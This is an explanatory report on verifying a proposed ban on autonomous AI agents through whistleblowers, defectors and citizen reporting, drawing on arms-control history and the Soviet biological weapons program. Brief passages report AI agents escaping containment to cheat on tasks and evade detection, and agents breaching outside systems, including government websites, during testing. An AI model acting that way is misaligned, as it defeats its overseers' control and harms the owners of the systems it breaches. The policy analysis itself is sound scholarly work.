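# Whistleblowers, defectors and societal verification in detecting covert AI agent work

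## What would a ban on autonomous AI agents have to detect, and who could report a breach?

Societal verification means checking compliance with a treaty or rule through reports from citizens and employees, rather than instruments and expert inspection teams. The idea comes from arms control. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because some proposals would let developers build AI as a tool but forbid them to build general-purpose AI that acts on its own. A secret project that broke such a rule might leave few physical traces, in which case the people working on it could be the best source of evidence.

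A tool AI, such as a program that predicts a protein's shape, answers a question or performs a bounded task on request. It pursues no goals of its own over time. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. An agent told to find buyers for a product might search the web, write to likely customers and change its plan when nobody replies.

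### What the proposals would forbid

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for a tool-only future, but he would not forbid every AI agent. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of very capable humans. A self-driving car would stay legal because it is narrow, a personal assistant because its ability is limited, and a highly intelligent general system because it only answers questions. To prevent the dangerous combination, Aguirre wants governments to cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 operations, more than any developer had used on a model when he wrote, and to cap the speed at which models run. Developers who combined all three properties anyway would be strictly liable for any harm, and the most capable systems would need a license before development began.

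An auditor can count operations, but autonomy is harder to measure. Aguirre concedes in a note that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous, whatever its builders intended.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI, which combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that gives probabilistic answers to questions. Such a system could help scientists. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. The proposal supports the case for a ban by answering the objection that giving up agents means giving up most of what AI could do for science and medicine. However, it is a technical design rather than a legal ban, and its use as a guardrail assumes that people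 will keep building agents. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, has since founded LawZero to build such an alternative, with $40 million from philanthropists according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The work has become more pressing for him in light of incidents in 2026, described in his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to evade detection.

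*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a related proposal that comes closer to treaty language. The United States and China would lead a halt to progress toward AI far beyond human ability, while everyone could keep using existing systems. The agreement would prohibit some research and any training run above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

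No ban on autonomous agents is in force anywhere. The closest proposal in the US Congress is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill targets a level of capability that an agent could fall well below. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass but reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it. Three other bills had been proposed by early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

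Diplomacy has gone less far. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for serious AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI.

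Companies build agents in the open. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues described general-purpose agents as the leading companies' main direction. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that by September 2026 the companies were disclosing that their agents had breached outside systems during testing, including government websites. Covert agent work means secretly developing autonomous agents in breach of a tool-only rule. Nobody can do this yet because no such rule is in force, so claims about how to catch it rest on analogy with weapons programs and on plans for other kinds of AI agreement.

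### What chips and power meters can show

The most developed of those plans is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND. It borrows two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party that tries, honestly or not, to show that it is complying, and the Verifier is the party that checks. A Prover can be a company, but under a treaty it would often be a government answering for the companies on its territory. The Verifier can be another government or a third party, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is for nuclear material.

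In their scheme the Prover first declares its large computing clusters and what it does with them. The Verifier then has four things to establish:

- the declared work took place as described;
- that work obeys the rule;
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work on the side;
- no large clusters exist that the Prover failed to declare.

A cheater needs only one gap, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest of the four checks will catch it. Under a tool-only rule, a developer could describe the training of an agent as the training of a tool, train the agent on a declared cluster during hours left out of its report, or use chips that the Verifier doesn't know about.

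Physical evidence is useful for detecting large-scale computing, because large data centers need a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialized chips, which few companies make. It is less useful for showing what the computing is for. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs or actions that succeed at a task, can produce an agent that operates a computer, but developers also use it on models that only solve mathematics problems. A power meter would register both kinds of training. Baker and colleagues think that signals such as power draw may distinguish a model's development from its everyday use, but find them too coarse to verify a ban on one particular kind of development. A ban on agents would be a rule of this kind. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had earlier judged that classifying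 chip activity by power consumption would probably be difficult if a state was trying to hide something.

More intrusive devices could do better. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips run, and taps on the cables between chips could intercept the data they exchange. Either might let a Verifier examine the code and data directly. Both still face unsolved technical problems, and they would cover only the chips where someone has set them up.

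Research may also need very little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, which are high-end Nvidia AI chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 such chips, worth around $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A secret team could do a fair amount of early work within that strict limit. Scaling the results up is harder to hide, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so the team would have to run large experiments to test them.

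### Five kinds of human source

If a Verifier can learn so little about purpose from machines, it has to ask people. These sources can be grouped by who starts the contact and whether the Prover consents to it.

| Source | Who starts the contact | Does the Prover consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower: an insider who deliberately reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it | The insider | Sometimes; a formal program works best with consent, a lone report needs none |
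| Defector: an insider who leaves a state's control and tells another state or the public what they know | Usually the insider | No |
| Citizen reporter: a member of the public who tells an international authority about a violation in their own country | The citizen | At most in advance, by signing a treaty that protects such reports |
| Interviewed employee: a worker who answers an inspector's questions | The Verifier | Yes, as a rule |
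| Recruited spy: an insider who secretly passes information to a foreign intelligence service | Usually the foreign service | No |

The physicist Joseph Rotblat called the practice in the third row "citizen's reporting". One person can pass through several of these categories. For example, an engineer whose complaint has no effect at home may leave the country and repeat it abroad.

Who starts the contact affects what a Verifier can learn. To interview an employee or recruit a spy, the Verifier must already have some idea of where to look. A volunteer can reveal a project that nobody suspected, which makes volunteers especially valuable for detecting hidden work. But volunteers choose to come forward, and grievances, hopes of reward and misunderstandings can distort what they report. An interviewed employee has not made that choice and may reveal something by accident.

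A Prover that agrees to interviews can give inspectors regular access to its staff, but it can also coach those staff or have an official sit in. Sources who talk without the Prover's consent escape some of that control but face greater personal risk. Other countries may also find these sources' claims harder to check, especially when the claims are relayed only by the intelligence service that received them.

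### Where insiders fit in the plans for verifying AI agreements

Baker and colleagues build their scheme from six "layers", each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. Three are technical: features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend mainly on people, and on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret.

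In the first layer, whistleblower programs, employees could see in confidence some of what their employer has declared, so they would know when a declaration was false. Regular in-person meetings with the Verifier would make it harder for the employer to suppress a report, and rewards or anonymity could encourage employees to make one. The second layer is interviews, on an agreed and narrow range of questions, in which staff might reveal a violation without meaning to. Colluding employees can lie, and the authors decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

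The third layer is national intelligence, which includes intercepted communications, hacking and human sources. Recruited spies belong here, and in practice so would most defectors, since intelligence services usually question them. Of the personnel-based layers, this is the only one that Baker and colleagues expect may work without the Prover's cooperation. A whistleblower program could also exist without that cooperation, but it would lose the regular meetings with staff. Baker and colleagues also note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Citizen reporters have no obvious place in a scheme that draws on the AI workforce, though a channel built for employees could presumably take their reports too.

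The authors conclude that the three personnel-based layers are simple, have precedents and could start on short notice, but that their reliability is unclear. Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, any of whom might talk. A determined violator can confine the secret to a small group that it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. The layers' effectiveness therefore depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are, and nobody has measured either for a secret AI project.

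Reports from insiders look more valuable when compared with the technical layers of verification, which Baker and colleagues expect a violator to be able to get around until research on them makes substantial progress. Insiders also protect the technical layers, because a state would need people to tamper with sensors or slip a compromised design into a chip factory, and any of them could report it.

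The paper covers computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. Its authors doubt that the personnel-based layers would be robust for small-scale use of powerful models, since so few people need to take part. This limitation matters more for a ban on agents than for the agreements they had in mind. If Aguirre is right that a capable general system may be easy to turn autonomous, a handful of people could breach the ban by converting a lawful tool into an agent, and hundreds of potential witnesses to the original training would have seen nothing illegal.

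Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, deals directly with smaller projects in a 2026 paper on how governments could verify a halt to frontier AI research. The paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups: eight to find or deter covert projects, twelve to monitor organizations that have declared themselves, five to check the use of known chips, and three to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher leaves open which research the halt would cover, so much of the list would also apply to research on agents. He sorts each group by priority, and whistleblowers come first among the mechanisms for covert projects, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews and international search warrants. He concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would likely be the most effective ways to detect such projects. For declared organizations he prefers automated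 methods, such as software that reviews a company's code.

The order reflects an informal weighing of costs against benefits, so a mechanism can rank high partly because it is cheap and does little harm to privacy. Scher did not test how often whistleblowers would expose a hidden project, but he does expect there to be fewer projects to find. He guesses that making the research a crime would reduce total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. Those who carried on would presumably be the most committed or have government backing, and their colleagues might be the least inclined to report them.

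Both papers also describe a future with fewer insiders to ask. Scher wrote in June 2026 that humans remained important in AI research, but that AI systems might do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement took effect. A covert project would then need computing power but hardly any researchers. Baker and colleagues still expect some people to remain as leaders, overseers of AI systems in use, and crews who build and maintain data centers. The crews would know that a data center existed but might not know what the AI systems inside it were being trained to do.

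## Where did the idea of citizens reporting treaty violations come from?

The idea that citizens could help police a disarmament treaty is almost as old as nuclear weapons. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023), Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, raised it in a 1946 essay. Detailed proposals followed in the late 1950s, as diplomats began to discuss "general and complete disarmament" and had to ask how countries would check on one another.

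### The early proposals

Lewis Bohn set out a version of the idea in a 1956 memorandum for RAND. RAND's later *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes the approach as seeking violations "in people, not in places". Bohn wanted the treaty to require every government to criminalize hiding a known violation from the international agency. Governments would also have to publicize that law, and failing to do so would be a major violation.

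Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, reached a similar idea independently. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, reported on a study of how inspectors might catch secret arms production, and found limits to every technique that examined only physical things. His remedy started from the amount of labor a violation would need. He estimated that devastating a major country would take 200 to 400 large missiles, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. Any one of the many people involved could expose the project by defecting.

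Melman called his method "inspection by the people". The international inspectors would publish a list of suspicious signs, protect anyone who reported one and, if necessary, help that person move abroad. Reports would come by ordinary mail. The inspectors would keep mailing themselves test letters from all over the country to find out whether the government was intercepting reports.

The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn turned the idea into draft law in *World Peace Through World Law*, their proposal for a revised UN Charter. Anyone with information about a violation would have to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding people who reported violations and giving them and their families asylum, and no nation could penalize them, directly or indirectly.

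Szilard returned to the subject in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), a work of political fiction reissued as an e-book by Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2019). In the story, Soviet scientists propose that their government pay $1 million to any citizen who reveals a secret violation. An informant could bring the whole family to an office of the international commission and make a statement there. The government would deposit the money at once and could recover it only by proving the report wrong. Informants who stayed in the country would collect their award in installments, appearing every six months to show that nobody had arrested or shot them. Harming an informant would count as a further violation, and reporting it would earn another $1 million.

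Szilard also made the proposal in earnest. In *On Disarmament*, a paper for the Pugwash conferences of scientists, Szilard (1961) worried that citizens would tire of looking if there was nothing to find, and that Soviet citizens might disbelieve a leader who blamed violations on disobedient subordinates. He therefore suggested a "game" in which a government would have small committees each hide a bomb. The committees would be allowed to lie and threaten, and would earn a bonus for every year their bomb stayed hidden. They would record what they had done in sealed envelopes, which the government would deposit with the international commission alongside envelopes holding blank sheets. By opening a random sample from time to time, other countries could estimate how long citizens usually took to find a hidden bomb.

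Szilard's was the only early proposal that included a way to measure how often citizens would catch a violation, but the game would have tested only the hiding of finished weapons. Szilard also assumed that citizens would find an illegal bomb as easily as one hidden for the game. This seems optimistic, because a government with a real secret to protect could frighten witnesses more than a committee could.

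Interest in the idea faded later in the 1960s. Bansak (2012) links the decline to the worsening Cold War and the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which let governments look for weapons without anyone's help.

### Rotblat's case for a legal duty

Joseph Rotblat, who had also worked on the wartime bomb project and later helped to found Pugwash, revived the idea after the Soviet Union collapsed. He introduced the term "societal verification" in 1992. Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, made an argument that runs as follows:

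1. Instruments and inspectors can protect a treaty that cuts nuclear arsenals to a few percent of their existing size.
2. They cannot protect a treaty that abolishes nuclear weapons. For other weapons, verification that is 90 to 95 percent effective is generally acceptable. But a state that kept even a few nuclear weapons in a disarmed world could blackmail the rest, so the error has to be close to zero.
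3. Keeping a secret arsenal, or preparing to build one, takes complex facilities and many people with specialized skills.
4. Some of those people would tell an international authority if the law allowed and expected it. The treaty should therefore require every member state to make reporting both a right and a civic duty under national law.

The fourth step matters because telling a foreign body about military secrets is normally a crime. Rotblat reasoned that, with a clause in the treaty, a person who reported a violation would be obeying their own country's law.

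He also wanted scientists to form watchdog organizations. These would keep a register of experts and notice when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would watch for projects that recruited more young scientists than their declared purpose could justify.

The second and third steps are in tension. Abolition is hard to verify because a handful of weapons would be dangerous, but a handful may not need many people. Portnoy (1971) had already made this point in *Arms Control Procedure*. He wrote that thousands of citizens would know about a missile program large enough to upset the balance between the superpowers, whereas "a small cabal of scientists and politicians" might put together three or four warheads that fit in suitcases. Melman had found something similar when he asked three teams to plan ways of evading his inspectors. The teams thought it would be very difficult to produce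 complex weapons secretly, but one thought a country could probably hide weapons while the treaty was being phased in. Rotblat replied only that even a hidden arsenal needs many people to maintain it, and gave no number.

Citizen reporting is therefore most convincing against large programs, which inspectors are also most likely to find. Turning a lawful AI tool into an agent would be more like Portnoy's suitcases than a large program.

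### What the 1958 poll measured

Rotblat's evidence that people would report came from a poll that was already 35 years old. William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, designed it for Melman's study. In March 1958, the American Institute of Public Opinion, its foreign affiliates and a Japanese newspaper interviewed 3,629 people in six countries. They asked whether an international organization should inspect all countries for nuclear weapons and missiles, whether everyone should have a duty to report secret attempts to make them, and whether the respondent would personally report "someone" in their country who was doing so. At least 70 percent in every country favored inspection. The other two questions produced these results:

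| Country | People interviewed | Favored a duty to report | Would report personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 80% | 83% |

Among scientists and engineers, 84 percent said they would report a violation, compared with 69 percent of other respondents. Rotblat concluded that scientists and engineers were the key group for citizen reporting. But only 51 of them took part, so 84 percent is about 43 people. The comparison also pools all six countries, so some of the gap could reflect where the scientists lived. Some national samples were also skewed. In Japan, 43 percent of respondents were college graduates, and in India less than a quarter were women.

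A larger problem, as Portnoy pointed out, is that nobody knows how many respondents took "someone" to include their own government. Some evidence suggests that many did not. Americans who explained their answers often said that citizens should obey the law. Evan also put the questions to 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organization he chose for its patriotism, and 59 percent said they would report, which is surprisingly high if they were imagining reporting the US government.

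The poll measured only what people in democracies said they would do under a law that did not exist. Evan warned that opinions on such unfamiliar questions might be weakly held and so predict behavior poorly. Melman replied that even if only half of the willing acted, they would still be a massive obstacle to secret rearmament. That would be true if a government picked its weapons builders at random, but it can choose people who believe in the project. Melman described how the organizers of secret arms production in Weimar Germany and in Palestine drew on strong ideological commitment among the population.

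### Disloyalty, hoaxes, dictatorships and informers

Rotblat expected many people to see reporting as disloyal. He answered that people had already extended their loyalty from the family to the nation, and that nuclear weapons now made it necessary to extend it to mankind. He thought scientists, with their international culture, could lead the way, and that a change in the law would remove the stigma of reporting.

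Portnoy was less hopeful about the law. He thought that people who received contradictory signals from their government would mostly do nothing, and would report only if they saw the treaty as good for themselves and their country. *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification* (Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim), a later exchange among specialists from three developing countries, suggests that many people would not see it that way. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan of India argues that people in many former colonies regard arms control as an instrument of Western domination. Someone who helped enforce it might look unpatriotic and face official retaliation without having broken any law. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim of Malaysia doubts that the legal duty Rotblat proposed would overcome such cynicism on its own.

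False reports worried Rotblat more. A flood of them could overwhelm the system or cause an international crisis, and a government planning a violation might send them for that reason. He proposed to ignore anonymous reports, investigate the people behind the rest and punish deliberate lies, but he admitted the problem needed more study. Ignoring anonymous reports would lose useful information, because the insiders with the most to fear are the most likely to withhold their names.

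Portnoy offered some evidence that an international body can handle many complaints. The European Commission on Human Rights had received over 4,600 applications since 1953. It rejected about 95 percent of them without asking the accused government to comment, and sent only about 18 cases on for a decision. But its applicants usually complained about something that had happened to them, whereas a report of a hidden weapon might be impossible to assess without intelligence or a visit. Portnoy therefore suggested letting a rival power first check each report against its own intelligence. He conceded that this could expose legitimate secrets and cause constant disputes, and advised using citizens' reports only to supplement other methods at first.

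Rotblat used Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his example of a dictatorship. He argued that if Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would assume it wanted nuclear weapons and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept international monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. Rotblat explained how an Iraqi could deliver a report but not why they would risk it. Szilard's six-monthly appearances were at least meant to keep informants alive, but he was undecided whether the Soviet government could create the necessary trust even if it wanted to. Melman thought that if Soviet citizens remained afraid to criticize their government, inspectors there would have to work almost entirely without their help.

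Rotblat barely addressed the danger of creating a society of informers. He discussed how unpleasant it is to spy on colleagues, and claimed that his register of scientists would avoid the appearance of spying. But he did not consider that people might use a duty to report to settle scores, or that a government might use the register to watch its critics. The danger is easy to see in one of Portnoy's arguments for optimism, that Soviet citizens might take readily to reporting because they already had a tradition of helping to enforce the law. He cited volunteer police and "comrades' courts", in which neighbors and co-workers judged one another.

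### From informants to smartphones

American officials took up Rotblat's term two decades later to describe something less confrontational. Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, suggested in 2012 that sensors in mobile phones could let citizens help to detect violations. Bansak gives the example of a tremor-detecting app that whole populations could use to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Gottemoeller also imagined a government recruiting its citizens and their phones to prove that it was hiding nothing. She acknowledged that the government, as organizer of the search, could manipulate the results.

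Two years later, a working group that included several US officials completed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014). The report defined societal verification as the use by states and international organizations of information that individuals and expert communities produce, such as social media posts and analyses of commercial satellite images. The group rejected "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies".

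This version is safer for the people involved and has proved practical. Independent analysts now routinely study satellite images of suspected nuclear sites. But Al-Sayed and colleagues observe that most of these analysts work in the United States and Western Europe, and tend to examine countries that their own governments already suspect. Rotblat, however, wanted citizens to hold their own governments to account. The new tools also mostly record physical things. Bohn and Melman wanted to learn what people knew, and a ban on AI agents would need that kind of information.

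### Has any treaty adopted the duty?

No arms-control treaty in force appears to give citizens a duty to report violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member state to make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do, but it does not require those people to report anyone else. Advocates tried to add a reporting duty, known as a "Rotblat clause", to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which countries negotiated in 2017, but Al-Sayed and colleagues report that the negotiators did not agree to it. The negotiating states already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and no country that has such weapons has joined the treaty.

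The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty, provides for citizen reporting and for the protection of people who report. Costa Rica submitted it to the United Nations in 1997. International associations of lawyers, engineers and physicians published a revised text in IALANA, INESAP and IPPNW's *Security and Survival* (1999), and the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008) contains a further update from Costa Rica and Malaysia. Governments have never adopted the convention, so the insiders who have exposed secret weapons programs had no treaty that obliged them to speak or promised to protect them.

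## What did defectors reveal about secret weapons programmes?

The Soviet biological weapons program is probably the best-documented case of insiders exposing a violation of an arms-control treaty. Western intelligence services had long suspected it existed, but they knew little about its scale or purpose until two senior scientists left the country, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Neither departure ended the program, whereas a nuclear engineer's defection from Taiwan in 1988 had a much quicker effect. In Iraq, a general's flight in 1995 led the government to make new admissions before UN inspectors had interviewed him.

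### A weapons program behind a civilian agency

Soviet scientists began working on biological weapons in the 1920s. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, banned such weapons, but by then the Soviet government had decided on a large expansion. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the country's leaders. The Communist Party had suppressed genetics for decades, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that the government would pay to catch up only if the research promised weapons. Soviet officials' distrust of President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up its biological weapons helped his case.

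A top-secret order in 1971 called for a new organization, Biopreparat, which answered to the Ministry of Defense directorate that ran the weapons program. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier or harder to treat. Its cover was that of a civilian agency developing medicines and other biological products, which some of its institutes did. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that grew microbes to make drugs and protein, so new fermenters and laboratories were easy to explain. Managers also gave many staff cover stories about their own work.

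Biopreparat had 25,000 employees in the 1980s, according to Urban's *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993). *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, puts the whole program, including other ministries and agencies, at 65,000 people.

### What Western governments believed before 1989

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, near a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while the CIA suspected a weapons research accident. Many Western academics thought the CIA's case was weak.

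Christopher Davis, who worked on Soviet biological weapons for British defense intelligence, says in PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that by the second half of the 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed the Soviet Union had a substantial secret program. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail about the weapons themselves. They also met constant skepticism, partly because many people supposed the United States had abandoned biological weapons as ineffective.

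Davis was speaking with hindsight, but a Soviet source supports him. Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), reports that American officials were demanding entry to Soviet laboratories as early as 1986. By 1988 Biopreparat had written a manual that told employees how to answer inspectors' questions. Western suspicion therefore made the Soviet authorities prepare for visits, but it did not get inspectors into the laboratories.

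### What Pasechnik told Britain

In 1975 the Soviet authorities offered Pasechnik the chance to head a new institute in Leningrad. A University of Maryland (2013) presentation counts it among Biopreparat's four major research institutes. Because it stood in a city centre, its staff worked with harmless vaccine strains. They used an explosive chamber and aerosol rooms to find out which concentrations of germs would do the most damage. They also built a machine that turned cultures into fine powder and studied how cruise missiles could spread the germs.

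Pasechnik told Urban that nobody had directly explained the institute's purpose to him. He worked it out from top-secret documents that headquarters sent him, and learned only after he defected that the work broke a treaty. Lewis Bohn addressed this kind of ignorance in 1956, when he proposed that governments should have to publicize their citizens' duty to report. If the director of a major institute did not know the rule, his junior staff probably did not either, and they could not report a violation they did not recognize.

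In October 1989 Pasechnik traveled to Paris to visit a manufacturer of laboratory equipment. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's first deputy chief, had approved the trip. When a message called Pasechnik home early for a meeting, he told his assistant to stay on in Paris, then went to the British embassy and asked for asylum. His wife was waiting for him at the airport in Moscow. (Urban has him defecting during a trip to Britain, and Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but the account in Alibek and Handelman is more detailed and fits the dates in Soviet documents.)

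Pasechnik said he left because the work disgusted him and he wanted to help stop the program. Alibek's recollections suggest a different but compatible explanation. He remembered that Pasechnik seemed depressed, worried that he had accomplished too little and expected the authorities to retire him at 55.

He described the network to the British as he knew it. Scientists at Obolensk, outside Moscow, produced plague and anthrax bacteria. Others at Koltsovo in Siberia worked on lethal viruses, and teams on an island in the Aral Sea tested germs on tethered animals. In 1984 Biopreparat's council had ordered intensive work on plague to develop a strain that would resist the antibiotics Western doctors might use. Davis was most alarmed by evidence that much of the program was "strategic", meaning it could decide the outcome of a war by spreading contagious disease among civilians.

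Pasechnik also volunteered facts that made the threat look smaller. He said that work on antibiotic-resistant plague had not yet succeeded when he left, and he doubted that plague shells would be much use in battle, because the disease takes too long to develop. A defector who wanted to impress his hosts would have had little reason to say either thing. He had not worked on weapons production, however, and Alibek and Handelman write that his former colleagues took comfort in thinking that much of what he could say about it would be hearsay.

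### How Britain and the United States tested his account

Davis and specialists from other fields questioned Pasechnik for months. His account added detail to the outline they already had, and British officials soon shared it with the United States. According to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), an introduction to a set of internal Soviet documents, the two countries' ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow in May 1990. After further denials and a long negotiation, the Soviet government agreed to let a small British and American team visit four sites over two weeks in January 1991.

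By then the Soviet hosts had had more than a year to prepare. Soon after Pasechnik's defection, officials in Moscow decided to destroy everything at his institute related to secret weapons work. Alibek was in charge of preparing for inspections. A task force with a budget equivalent to $400,000 drew up blueprints for a fictional biodefense plant to explain why the laboratories needed such high levels of protection. The head of the institute responsible for the scheme warned Alibek that only the most gullible visitor would believe the giant fermenters and test chambers were for making pesticides, but Alibek rejected the report and told him to keep working.

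The warning was sound. At Obolensk, Davis found a dark steel chamber, and his hosts said its lights were not working. A colleague handed him a flashlight, but a Soviet official seized his hand and held it until an interpreter intervened. The chamber's inner door was badly dented, as if someone had set off explosives inside to spread germs. His hosts said workmen had hammered it because it did not fit. At Koltsovo, someone mentioned cloning smallpox DNA, though the institute had no permission to keep the virus. When the visitors asked about it, the tour stopped for about an hour while staff made phone calls.

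Davis told PBS Frontline that the sites were otherwise spotless. The team came home more suspicious but had found no weapon, and their hosts had offered a civilian or defensive explanation for every piece of equipment. The dented door was significant only to people who already knew, from Pasechnik and other intelligence, what the chamber was for. An inspector trying to tell whether an AI system was being trained as an agent or a tool would face the same difficulty.

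The best corroboration came much later, from the Soviet government's own files. Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, had collected papers in which senior officials discussed how to keep up the deception. The papers are especially strong evidence because their writers did not expect foreigners to read them. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the United States. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons, and the ministry withdrew the idea. The day after the Western protest in May, the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memo that, in Hoffman's reading, misled even him.

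### What Alibek added, and which of his claims are disputed

Alibek was an army colonel who had supervised weapons tests and managed factories before he became Biopreparat's second in command in 1988. Late in 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites. He had believed what the authorities taught him, that the United States still had a program, but he found abandoned buildings. In PBS Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, an interview that uses his original name, he recalls a general telling subordinates they would lose their jobs if they found no evidence of an American program. Alibek reported that there was none. He resigned from the army in January 1992 and left for the United States with his family later that year.

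Alibek could describe what Pasechnik had seen only from a distance. He said the military had stored about 20 tons each of plague and smallpox and had produced hundreds of tons of anthrax. At a meeting in 1988, he said, he and three officers worked out how long it would take to fill missile warheads with anthrax for an attack on Western cities. He described how his scientists had made a weapon from Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, using a strain taken from a colleague who had died of it. He could also explain the deceptions Davis's team had encountered, because he had organized many of them.

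Some of what Alibek wrote is wrong or unconfirmed. In a private letter, Matthew Meselson (2000), a Harvard biologist who had investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak, accepted Alibek's account of his own activities at Stepnogorsk, a weapons plant in Kazakhstan that Alibek had once run, but thought much of the rest needed independent confirmation. Alibek dated the Sverdlovsk accident to March 30, 1979, when the wind blew in the opposite direction from the one that carried the anthrax. Meselson and his colleagues had told Alibek about the discrepancy months before the memoir appeared, but he left the date in. Meselson concluded that Alibek was "not scrupulous about checking what he has heard from others."

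Other parts of the memoir conflict with the Soviet files. Alibek places the Western protest in late 1989, months too early. He also portrays the military as keeping Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze uninformed, but Hoffman's documents show that Shevardnadze knew about the concealment and took part in discussing it. Alibek's claims about Soviet work on a hybrid of smallpox and another virus remain uncertain. Davis thought such research was probably at the very edge of what was possible, and Russians have dismissed it as nonsense.

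Meselson's distinction between what Alibek did and what he heard is a good guide to the whole account. It casts some doubt on Alibek's claims about war plans, because Zilinskas writes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions. When Zilinskas and Leitenberg asked former weapons scientists how the military intended to use their products, the scientists gave educated guesses based on remarks by military colleagues. This doesn't undermine the main charge, since Russia's own government soon confirmed that the program had been offensive and illegal.

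### What Russia admitted

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program to British officials early in 1992 and banned it that April. His government then confirmed in a declaration to the United Nations that offensive research had taken place at several sites, including Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, all three of which Pasechnik had named.

The work seems to have continued after Yeltsin ordered it to stop. In August 1992 the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that they believed parts of the program were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. They mentioned a project to mass-produce plague that could resist 16 antibiotics. When Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute that December, the new director told him that the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe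 the director.

In September 1992 Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its biological facilities, but it never opened the military ones. After Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999, the government went back to claiming that all the research had been defensive.

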